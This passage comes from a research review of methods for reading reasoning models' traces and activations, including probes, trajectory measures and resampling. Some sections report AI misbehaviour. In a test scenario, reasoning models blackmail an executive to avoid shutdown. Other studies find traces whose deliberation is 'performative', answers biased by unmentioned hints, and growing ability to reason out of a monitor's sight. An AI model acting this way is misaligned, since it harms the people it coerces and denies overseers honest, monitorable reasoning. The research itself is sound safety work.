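The comparison score is zero because the problems were selected as ones the base model had failed eight times in a row. Suppose the model solves a problem one time in ten. It has a 43 per cent chance of failing eight attempts in a row, and a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight new attempts, even without steering. Running the unsteered model eight more times would have given a fair baseline. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would also have tested whether the fitted regimes matter, since any disturbance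 might make the eight attempts more varied.

It is also unclear whether the intervention transfers a way of reasoning. When the chance of staying in the current regime is 0.8, steering at the strength the researchers used raises the weight on staying to more than 0.999. Most of the steering would therefore keep the base model in its current regime instead of leading it through the reasoning model's sequence of regimes.

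### Dropping weak beginnings

Harrasse and colleagues also used the regimes to choose between traces. Their method, PrefixGuard, generates four partial traces, up to a quarter of the token limit, and scores each one. Partial traces that spend much of their time in regimes associated with wrong answers score lower. PrefixGuard then completes the highest-scoring partial trace, generates new traces, and uses another fixed score to select the final answer.

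On problems that the base models failed in all eight attempts, PrefixGuard beat ordinary voting in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.5 percentage points on average. The largest gain was for Qwen-14B on SVAMP, from 87.5 to 100 per cent, but the standard deviation of the voting result was 21.7 points. On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored 2.1 points lower with PrefixGuard than with voting.

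These gains don't depend on the regimes being real, because a useful score only has to separate good beginnings from bad ones. The regimes may not be responsible for the gains either, since the score for partial traces combines four quantities, one of which is a quality measure taken from the encoder. Running the same procedure without the regime-based quantities would show how much they contribute.

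### Recurrence analysis

Researchers can also study repetition in the activations without fitting any states. *Is my model “mind blurting”?* (Pham, Jafari and Salim, 2026) starts with a table of every pair of tokens in a trace and marks the pairs whose final-layer activations are similar. It sets the similarity threshold so that a tenth of all pairs are marked.

A diagonal line in this table means that the model passed through a similar series of activations twice. Determinism is the share of marks that fall on diagonals at least three marks long. A vertical line means that the activations stayed close to one earlier point for several tokens, and laminarity is the share of marks on such lines. In the pencil trace, steps 3 to 6 resemble steps 7 to 10 in order, which gives a diagonal of length four. If pairs with a cosine distance below 0.1 count as similar, the trace has 13 similar pairs,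 so determinism is 4/13, or 0.31.

Pham and colleagues calculated these measures in sliding windows of 150 tokens for 3,600 traces of a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solving logic-grid puzzles of nine sizes. A classifier using the averages, variability and trends of the measures identified the puzzle's size 36.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 29.0 per cent using trace length alone and 11.1 per cent for guessing. The most useful feature was how much determinism varied over the trace.

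Recurrence predicted correctness about as well as length did, with the two classifiers reaching accuracies of 85.0 and 85.6 per cent. Recurrence measures averaged over the whole trace were far less accurate, at 16.8 per cent for puzzle size and 55.0 per cent for correctness. Pham and colleagues take this as evidence that changes during the trace matter. However, the windowed features may also carry information about length, because trends and variability can depend on the number of windows. Comparing a classifier that uses both length and recurrence with one that uses only length would show how much recurrence adds.

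The gain for puzzle size also needed a random forest, which can combine features in complicated ways; a simpler logistic regression reached only 29.5 per cent. Because final-layer activations are close to the choice of the next word, some of the recurrence probably reflects repeated wording. Applying the same analysis to the text would separate that part from the rest.

### When a pattern appears without the mechanism

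*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested claims about internal patterns more strictly, though in models that reason without text. Such a model feeds an internal vector, called a latent thought, back in as its next input instead of writing a step. The main experiments used versions of GPT-2 small with at most six latent thoughts, so the results don't directly apply to long written traces.

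Earlier work found that one such model, Coconut, seemed to search a graph by holding several possible paths in its thoughts and gradually narrowing them down. Aswal and colleagues found the same narrowing in a control model that had the same training schedule but used fixed, learned tokens in place of the fed-back vectors, so the pattern doesn't require the feedback.

The thoughts also had little effect on the graph task, where the pattern appeared. Removing them lowered Coconut's accuracy from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent on that task, but from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent on arithmetic. Copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any fitted rule on the graph task, while the thoughts changed more from step to step on arithmetic. In these models, the answer often didn't depend on the states that persisted.

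The researchers then strengthened or removed particular directions within the thoughts, using random directions as a control. On arithmetic, removing the directions that most affected the model's loss lowered accuracy, while removing random ones had almost no effect. But strengthening random directions changed answers about as often as strengthening the important ones. Evidently, a strong enough push in any direction can change a model's answers, so the transplantation test needs a random push for comparison.

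## Reading the coming answer from internal activations

Fitted regimes describe how a model's activations move, but not which answer the model will reach. Researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, to predict that answer from the activations.

### How a probe works

The simplest kind of probe is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If there are several possible answers, it uses a separate set of weights for each. To train it, researchers record a model's activations on many questions, along with the answers the model ends up giving. They then adjust the probe's weights, leaving the language model unchanged, until the probe gives those answers high probabilities, and test it on new questions.

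In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b, to predict the answer the model would give, right or wrong. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

On DeepSeek-R1, a linear probe that read one token at a time was right only 31.9 per cent of the time, averaged over the trace, compared with about 28 per cent for guessing. The model evidently doesn't keep its coming answer at every token in a form a linear probe can read. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which reads all the tokens so far and was right 88.0 per cent of the time. It gives each token a score, converts the scores into weights proportional to *e*^score, and classifies the weighted average. If one token scores 5 and 99 others score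 0, it gets 60 per cent of the weight, whereas a plain average would give it 1 per cent.

The probe was trained on traces cut off at random points, so it learned to work at any stage. Running it on progressively longer prefixes of a trace gives a probability for each of the four answers at each point.

A powerful enough probe might compute the answers itself instead of reading them from the model's activations. The researchers' check doesn't rule this out. They trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2 per cent, but even a probe capable of solving the questions would have failed, because random labels have no pattern to learn. Comparing layers gives better evidence. DeepSeek-R1's early layers also carry the words of the question, so a probe that solved the questions itself should have had some success with them, but the answer became readable only from about layer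 20. This argument is weaker for gpt-oss-120b, because probes had some success with its first few layers.

### Easy and hard questions

At the same points in each trace, Boppana and colleagues also forced the model to give an answer, and asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the text so far and name the answer the text was leading to. This text monitor could reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet favour an answer.

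On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. The researchers call the text before that point "performative" because it reads like deliberation although the answer can already be decoded. For a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability above 0.9 before the trace began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

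On the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The probes, trained only on MMLU-Redux, were less accurate here, at 67.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. Poor transfer could make an answer seem to emerge later than it does, but forced answers, which require no training, also improved gradually.

The researchers compared how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the trace. The table gives the average difference in slope between the monitor and each of the other two methods.

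| Model and benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for gpt-oss-120b. The measure also captures how the gap between two methods changes, not its size. If the probe stayed 40 percentage points ahead of the monitor throughout, the difference between their slopes would be zero.

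Some of the gap between the probe and the monitor on easy questions is unavoidable, because at the very start the monitor has no text to read. An accurate probe at that point shows only that the model can answer without reasoning. The gap persists after the model has written something, which is more informative. However, the monitor was instructed not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, while the probe always had to choose an answer. A monitor that gave probabilities for all four answers would be a fairer comparison, and might catch up sooner.

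The probes also did better on larger models. Average accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose from 55.4 per cent for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4 per cent for one with 32 billion, compared with 88.0 per cent for the full model. This fits the idea that larger models can recall more answers without working them out. But many of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed to learn, so the comparison between model sizes is rough.

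### Backtracking and sudden realisations

Backtracking or an "aha" moment when a model's answer was already settled would suggest that the text was for show. Gemini labelled the steps where a model backtracked, had a realisation or reconsidered. According to the abstract of *Reasoning Theater*, these steps occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe shows large shifts.

The paper's measurements are less one-sided. The researchers called a trace highly confident if the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout, as it did in 215 of the 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux. Turning points made up 2.0 per cent of the steps in these traces and 4.5 per cent in the others. If traces in both groups were equally long, about a quarter of all turning points would occur in the highly confident ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6 per cent. The other traces didn't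 necessarily contain a large shift, because a trace where the probe's confidence hovered around 85 per cent would also be in that group.

Within a trace, turning points didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's output. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a shift of 20 percentage points as in stretches without one. The pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for gpt-oss-120b, turning points tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially when the researchers used a different window or threshold. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain at some point in a response, but not a reliable sign of when its answer changed.

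### Stopping when the probe is confident

The DeepSeek-R1 probes were well calibrated, so a program can stop a trace once the probe's confidence passes a threshold and return the probe's answer. The paper's abstract reports token savings of up to 80 per cent on MMLU-Redux and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. In the main text's results for DeepSeek-R1, a 95 per cent threshold saved 68 per cent of tokens on MMLU-Redux, and an 80 per cent threshold saved 50 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. Both kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy.

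The savings on MMLU-Redux may mostly reflect how easy the questions are. Forced answers were already accurate at the start, so skipping the trace entirely would save even more. The probe is more useful if it can pick out the questions that need reasoning.

### What a decodable answer proves

A probe can predict an answer that the model later changes. Even if the probe is well calibrated, when it gives an answer a probability of 0.9, the model will end on a different answer in about one run out of ten. Boppana and colleagues describe a case in which the model was asked for the output of a command in Python 3, and the probe reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer based on Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. A program that stopped the model at 90 per cent confidence would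 have returned the Python 2 answer.

Forced answers show somewhat more than probes, because the model itself turns the information into an answer. But they don't show that the model would have used that information in its normal trace, which only an intervention can test.

A decodable property may have little influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, probes could read a problem's difficulty from the activations. But when the researchers pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, the shape of the path didn't change in proportion to the push.

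### The path of a probe's readings

Probes can also predict some properties of a response before the model writes it. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, trained probes to predict whether a final response would be harmful or a mathematical answer wrong. They tested seven reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. In 3 to 12 per cent of responses, depending on the model and dataset, either the trace or the final response was harmful but not both, so judging those responses by the trace alone would be misleading.

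Readings from single tokens were too unstable to form a useful series, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. The researchers therefore used the highest value each feature had reached so far. If a feature has the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 at three tokens, its running maximum is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Its running average would be 0.2, 0.55 and 0.4, and each new token would affect the average less as the trace grew. On a test of harmfulness, the average AUROC was 0.925 with running maxima, 0.913 with running averages and 0.720 with single tokens.

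This smoothness comes partly from the method, because a running maximum can never fall, so a smooth series isn't evidence that the model's own state is stable. The probe's probability can still fall when a feature that counts against harm rises.

To use the whole path, the researchers summarised it with features such as its average, trend, peaks and last value, and trained a second classifier on them. For harmfulness, they compared this classifier with a single reading across 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 combinations where the single reading had an AUROC below 0.70, the path features raised it every time, by 0.217 on average. There was little room for improvement where the single reading was already good.

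The order of events may not explain most of this improvement. For Gemma-4-12B, a probe trained on one dataset had an AUROC of 0.307 on another, so it usually scored harmless responses as more harmful than harmful ones. Reversing its scores would give 0.693. Path features raised the AUROC to 0.802, and to 0.933 when the second classifier was trained on the new dataset. The single reading also covers both the question and the trace, so a harmful question might produce a high score even if the model refuses. The most useful path features for harmfulness included the last value and its ratio to the maximum, which could correct for this without detailed information about the path.

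The advantage of the path features was also unclear for responses whose harmfulness didn't match the trace, where a second source of evidence is most needed. The single reading and the path features both detected about 40 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The path features did better in six of eight comparisons, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Gains in mathematics were smaller. When the second classifier predicted errors in a category of MATH problems it hadn't seen, path features raised the AUROC by 0.063 on average and helped in 38 of 49 cases. In transfer between GSM8K and MATH, they gave no gain for the five Qwen and Llama models. They improved results a lot for the two Gemma models on GSM8K, where those models' single readings were especially poor.

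Chrabąszcz and colleagues report a correlation of −0.93 on GSM8K between the single reading's AUROC and the gain from path features. The correlation shows little by itself, because the gain is the path classifier's AUROC minus the single reading's. If the path classifier scored the same for every model, the correlation would be exactly −1.

For mathematics, the path features were nearly as accurate after 5 per cent of the trace as at the end. The researchers conclude that instability appears almost immediately. But most errors probably come later, so the early readings may reflect how hard the problem is for the model. For harmfulness, predictions improved gradually as the trace continued.

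### The shape of the activation path

Other studies measure the path of the activations without a probe. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, average the activations over blocks of 500 tokens, which gives one point per block, and compute three measures:

- Net change is the distance from the first point to the last, divided by the number of points.
- Cumulative change is the total length of all the moves between neighbouring points.
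- Aligned change is the average cosine of the angle between each move and the overall move from first point to last. It is 1 if every move goes straight towards the end.

A path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) ends 5 units from its start, so its net change is 5/3, or about 1.67. Its cumulative change is 3 + 4 = 7. The two moves have cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with the overall direction, so the aligned change is their average, 0.7. The study computes each measure at every layer and averages the results.

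With three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters each, the measures predicted correctness with average AUROCs of 0.71 on science questions, 0.74 on AIME problems and 0.73 on route-planning puzzles. Correct traces had more net and aligned change but less cumulative change. The entropy of the final answer did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44.

All three measures give short traces better scores, even if the activations move at random. Each extra move adds to the cumulative change. In a random walk, the distance from start to end grows only with the square root of the number of moves. Net change is that distance divided by the number of points, so it is lower for longer traces. The average cosine also falls with length. It is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of moves, or 0.33 for 9 moves and 0.17 for 36.

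Length may not fully explain the results, though. Vilas and colleagues generated traces one at a time, accepted the first whose score passed a threshold, and took a majority vote if none of five did. This used 48 per cent fewer tokens on average (up to 70 per cent) than always voting over five traces, and was 2.6 percentage points more accurate. Choosing the shortest of five traces was 1.4 points less accurate than voting. However, the largest gains came from the 30 AIME problems, where one extra correct answer raises accuracy by 3.3 points.

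### When correct and incorrect solutions diverge

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied when the paths of correct and incorrect solutions separate. They had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B write solutions in numbered steps and recorded the activations just before each step marker and just before the final answer.

In the instruction-tuned version on GSM8K, the average distance from step 1 to step 2 was almost the same for correct and incorrect solutions (170.1 and 169.8). The average distance from the last step to the answer was 115.0 for correct solutions and 101.6 for incorrect ones. A classifier using late activations predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers and 0.87 at the best layer. Classifiers using only the first steps reached about 0.63.

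Sun and colleagues conclude that correctness depends on how the model reaches its final state as well as on the state itself. However, the activations just before the answer alone had an average AUROC of 0.81, and including the last move added only 0.02. The late readings also come after the model has done the calculation, so they provide less of an early warning than it may seem.

Solution length doesn't explain the result. Predicting correctness from the number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.65, and when the researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions by length, the classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. Changing the dataset or format was a bigger problem. A classifier trained on GSM8K scored 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU and 0.60 on GSM8K solutions written without a fixed format.

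Detecting an error was also much easier than correcting it. When the classifier predicted a wrong answer, the researchers made the model write another step. This corrected 26 of the 90 flagged wrong answers but made 14 correct answers wrong, so accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points.

In another experiment, they pushed the activations back towards the average path of correct solutions whenever the activations moved too far from it. Accuracy rose from 75.4 to 83.0 per cent on six-step problems and from 67.7 to 75.4 per cent on seven-step ones, but hardly changed on shorter problems. These gains suggest the path can affect the answer, although this test, too, needs a comparison with random pushes.

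### Correcting the path for length

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* shows how much length can distort such comparisons. It measures directness, which is the distance from the first activation to the last divided by the length of the path between them. In the three-point example, directness is 5/7, or 0.71. In a random walk, it falls as the trace gets longer, from about 0.10 after 100 moves to 0.05 after 400.

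The study compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models on 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true). It estimated each problem's difficulty from 32 models' results. For each model, the researchers fitted a line predicting directness from the logarithm of trace length, then correlated the residuals with difficulty.

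On programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness in the reasoning models was −0.73 before correcting for trace length and +0.41 after. Traces for harder problems were less direct overall because they were longer, but they were more direct than expected for their length.

| Domain | Reasoning models, corrected | Ordinary models, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
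| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The evidence supports the claim in the paper's title well only for programming, where the pattern was already visible in the first 10 per cent of the solution and held separately for correct and incorrect solutions. In mathematics the correlations were weak, and in satisfiability both kinds of model showed the same pattern as each other.

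The size of the difference depends on how length is corrected for. Replacing the logarithm of length with 1 divided by its square root gave similar results, but fitting the logarithm of directness or comparing traces of similar length gave less stable results. The boundaries of the text are also uncertain for ordinary models. Reasoning models mark where their traces end, but for ordinary models the researchers had to infer where the solution stopped and the answer began.

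### Reasoning that leaves no text

A diagnostic based on the trace is more useful when the model does more of its reasoning in the trace. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason when they can't write a chain of thought. This ability improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 nats lowers perplexity from 7.4 to 6.7.

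The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its trace. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well the trace can be monitored, but concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor this way.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post from 5 December 2026, gathered evidence that base models with lower perplexity tend to become fine-tuned models that can do more without written reasoning. Perplexity might not be the cause, since these models may also differ in size, data and architecture. But the problem for monitoring is the same if better models do more without text for some other reason.

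If a model could solve the pencil problem before writing anything, its answer entropy would start near zero, but the trace might still contain steps labelled Plan, Implement and Verify that played no part in finding the answer. A probe or a forced answer at the start could show that the model already had the answer, but not how it computed it. The MMLU-Redux results suggest that this already happens on many easy questions.

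The effect depends on the task, because a model that can do more without text may still need text for harder problems. Before analysing a trace, researchers could therefore check how often the model gets the same question right without one. If it nearly always does, the trace is weak evidence about how the model reached the answer.

Further training may make traces more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a trace for its mutual information with the model's own output. The method improved monitoring in all three models they tested whose traces had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed them. In models with ordinary traces, it also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. However, a trace that gave the answer in its first line would contain all the information about that answer without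 showing how the model had reached it.

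## Resampling a trace to find the steps that change the answer

A probe can detect the answer a model will give from its activations, but it doesn't show which parts of the trace led to that answer. To test this by resampling, researchers have the model write new continuations from one point in the trace, then from another point a token or a sentence later. If the distribution of final answers differs between the two points, the text between them changed it.

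In the pencil example, the question "Wait, did Mia keep all 36?" raises the chance of the right answer by 50 percentage points compared with what the model would otherwise have written next.

This comparison is evidence that the sentence causes the change, because the model and the question are the same and only the text differs. It doesn't show how the network produces the effect, or whether the sentence's meaning, its tone or a single word is responsible. A step with a small effect may still be necessary. For example, step 7, "36 − 8 = 28 pencils are left", raises the chance that the final answer is 7 only from 0.90 to 0.97, because the model nearly always gets this subtraction right. The model may still need to write the step down.

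### Forking paths

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied this method to single tokens. They started with a response generated by always taking GPT-3.5's most likely token. At each position in the response, they took every alternative token with a probability of at least 5 per cent, up to ten, and generated 30 continuations from each. They then weighted the resulting answers by the model's probabilities to get a distribution over answers at that position. They did this for 30 questions from each of seven tasks, using about a million tokens per response.

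For one question, GPT-3.5 first had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". Almost all the probability then moved to Mia Sara, an actress born on 19 June of a different year, and stayed there.

Other forking points are harder to interpret. In one GSM8K problem, the leading answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis. In a physics question, the distribution collapsed where the model first wrote a numerical answer, which had a 54 per cent chance of starting with 9 and a 29 per cent chance of starting with 8. A forking point can therefore be the place where the model writes down a guess without any new reasoning.

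Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in each series. They found at least one in 63 per cent of responses on a task that involved joining the last letters of names, 43 per cent on MMLU and 27 per cent on GSM8K, but none on a coin-tracking task. Where they found no change, the language model usually favoured the same answer throughout.

Unlikely alternatives can still add up over a long response. If each token had a 1 per cent chance of causing a large change in the answer distribution, a 150-token response would avoid all such changes only 22 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁵⁰). In the study, this survival rate averaged between 13 and 33 per cent, depending on the task. A change counted as large if it was equivalent to moving about 42 percentage points of probability between two answers.

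### Sampling noise

Thirty continuations are enough to detect a collapse like the one at "Mia", but not to tell a small fork from chance variation. To distinguish them, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) generated 1.77 billion tokens, using 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two models with 8 billion parameters. An autonomous AI agent did the research and drafted the paper under human direction. The study resampled Llama 3 at every token and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 at every sentence, with 200 continuations per branch, or 1,000 for two of the questions.

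The curves looked jagged everywhere with about 20 continuations, but with hundreds they were mostly flat or slowly drifting, apart from sharp changes at a few forking points.

The jaggedness comes from sampling noise. If an answer's true probability is *p*, its share among *n* independent continuations has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a probability of 0.5, the standard error is 0.112 with 20 continuations and 0.035 with 200. Ten times as many continuations reduce it by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

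Suppose the true probability is 0.5 at two neighbouring points. With 20 continuations at each point, the estimates will differ by at least 20 percentage points about 27 per cent of the time. A 200-token response could show about 50 such jumps with no real change. With 200 continuations at each point, a jump of that size would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

For any model, the noise in independent continuations from the same text falls with the square root of the sample size, so a plot of log noise against log sample size should have a slope of −0.5. The fitted slopes were −0.490 for the two questions with 1,000 continuations, −0.476 for Llama on the full set and −0.484 for the distilled DeepSeek-R1. These slopes mainly confirm that the sampling worked. Little variation between neighbouring points remained once the noise was small, and this is the finding about the models.

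Because of this regularity, resampling needs fewer continuations. The researchers used an algorithm to find the sharp changes, then smoothed the curve between those changes by averaging neighbouring points. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, Llama's smoothed curves were about as accurate as unsmoothed ones with 100.

Smoothing worked less well at the forks, and at the largest ones it was slightly worse than using the raw data. Spacing the sampled tokens more widely raised the average error near forks, from 0.067 at every fourth token to 0.159 at every sixteenth. At wider spacings, the researchers effectively missed the fork.

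The researchers caution that they tested only multiple-choice questions and two fairly small models. They also capped continuations at 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the distilled DeepSeek-R1. This cap may itself create forks, because in one DeepSeek example the sharp change came where continuations stopped reaching an answer. The method's uncertainty intervals were also too narrow. On the questions used to develop the method, its 90 per cent intervals contained the reference value only 48 to 64 per cent of the time.

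### Which sentences matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of whole sentences, since a single token may matter only because it begins a particular sentence. They used a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters and chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace and generated 100 continuations at every sentence.

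A new continuation may begin with a sentence that means the same as the original, which makes the original look less important than it is. The researchers therefore kept only continuations whose first sentence, *T*, differed in meaning from the original sentence, *S*. They defined the importance of *S* as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance(*S*) = KL( p(answer | *T* differs from *S*) ‖ p(answer | *S*) )

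In the pencil example, the probabilities of 7 and 9 are 0.10 and 0.90 before step 5, and 0.60 and 0.40 after it. Without the filter, the divergence is 0.55 nats. Suppose that one continuation in ten from step 4 begins with a similar question about the 36 pencils, and that 60 per cent of those reach 7. The filter removes these continuations. Only 4.4 per cent of the rest reach 7, so the importance rises to 0.72 nats.

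Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty had more effect on the answer than those that recalled facts or did calculations. Forced answers, however, changed most after calculations. The two results are compatible because a plan can make a calculation almost inevitable. Resampling then shows the change at the plan, but forced answers show it only when the calculation produces a result.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its early reasoning pointed to 20, because it counted four binary digits for each 6. In sentence 13, it set out to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not show the rise, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

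Calculations may score low in importance partly because of the filter. If 95 of 100 continuations begin with the same calculation, the filter leaves only five for comparison, and those five may be unusual in other ways. The study's main results also cover only 20 traces.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) got a somewhat different ranking from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They generated 50 continuations per step and called a step consequential if they were at least 95 per cent sure that it changed the chance of the trace's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In correct traces from the smallest model with reasoning on, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were consequential most often. A model this small may make more arithmetic mistakes, so getting a calculation right could matter more. The researchers also treated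 paragraphs as steps and didn't filter out similar sentences. Using both measures on the same traces would show which difference matters.

Consequential steps were rare, partly because probability limits how many a trace can contain. Along a randomly sampled trace, the chance of finishing correctly changes by zero on average at each step and ends at 0 or 1. If it starts at *p*, the squared changes must add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is at most 0.25. A change of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to this total, so traces can contain at most 25 changes of that size or larger on average, however long they are. In traces of 500 steps, an average of at least 95 per cent of steps must therefore have smaller effects on correctness.

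### When removed content comes back

Replacing one sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea. If we replace "Wait, did Mia keep all 36?", the model may generate the same question two sentences later, and the original will seem to have had little effect.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, handle this by resampling again whenever the content reappears. They call the number of interventions needed to keep it out its resilience. They then compare traces that contain the sentence with those in which neither its replacement nor any later sentence has a similar meaning:

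importance++(*S*) = KL( p(answer | no sentence from *S* onwards resembles *S*) ‖ p(answer | *S*) )

The researchers applied this to a test scenario in which a model learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003 nats). Planning statements had more effect, although on the simpler measure, all types of sentence had seemed roughly equally important.

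A drawback of the correction is that it selects continuations by what the model writes later. If the model never mentions threatening the executive in its trace, it will rarely end up making a threat, so planning sentences are likely to look important almost by definition. This problem is smaller for the self-preservation result, since a model can blackmail someone without writing about its own survival. The researchers describe that result as suggestive, because a motive could affect the activations without appearing in the text.

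Some influences have no single turning point. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They took 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then moved longer and longer parts of each trace to a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, which suggests that the hint had slightly biased many sentences.

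However, these traces were chosen because they ended in the hinted answer. An answer's probability tends to rise along traces selected for reaching it, even without a hint. Traces that reached the same wrong answers without a hint would be a useful comparison.

### Progress, tangents and guesses

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, a team at Apple used resampling to track a model's progress towards the right answer. They defined a trace's potential at a given point as the chance that a completion from there is correct, and estimated it from 128 continuations at each of 20 points. The table shows how often four patterns occurred in correct traces on AIME 2024, excluding problems that a model always solved.

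| Model | Insight: rise of over 40 points between neighbouring points | Tangent: fall of at least 30 points | Monotone: no fall of over 10 points between neighbouring points | Late spike: below 5% just before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 5% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 9.5% | 42% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 46% | 33% | 15% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 37% | 40% | 17% | 5% |
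| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 55% | 41% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 18% | 36% | 0% |

With 128 continuations, chance alone would rarely produce a 40-point rise, so the insights are probably real. The monotone column is less reliable, because sampling noise would make about two in three traces fail the monotonicity test even if the true potential stayed at 0.5 throughout.

The paper says that reasoning models go on more tangents, but the table supports this only for the comparison with Qwen2.5. Both Llama models went on more tangents than Qwen3-32B.

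Some of the changes match what a person would find helpful or distracting. In one trace, the potential fell when Qwen2.5-7B tried an inequality that didn't solve the problem, and rose when the model identified a symmetry. It rose again after a simple calculation that the model often got wrong. A late spike usually meant a lucky guess that didn't follow from the earlier reasoning.

Useful text can also help a different model. Qwen3-0.6B solved more AIME 2025 problems when it continued from the first 20 per cent of traces by Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-20b, so at least part of the benefit doesn't depend on the internal state of the model that wrote the text.

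Resampling at a fixed number of points limits the number of tokens generated. With *N* continuations at each of *K* points in a trace of *T* tokens, the total is about *NKT*/2 tokens. For a 10,000-token trace, the settings in the table would require about 13 million tokens. But the points would be 500 tokens apart, which is too far to identify the sentence responsible for a change.

A model can have a high potential at the start before it can answer the question, because each continuation includes all the reasoning still to come. A model that reliably solves a problem by writing 5,000 tokens of calculations has a potential near 1 at the start, even if it couldn't answer without them. With reasoning turned on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely throughout to end correctly rose from 24 to 61 per cent. Du and colleagues conclude that more problems are effectively solved before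 the response begins, but the model may still need the reasoning to solve them. Forcing it to answer at the start would show whether it does.

### Recovery after an edit

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that most models recover when their reasoning trace is damaged. They edited correct traces from nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The seven types of edit included a false mathematical fact, a wrong step, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of the whole trace so far. They made each edit at five points, from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through the trace, and generated eight continuations each time.

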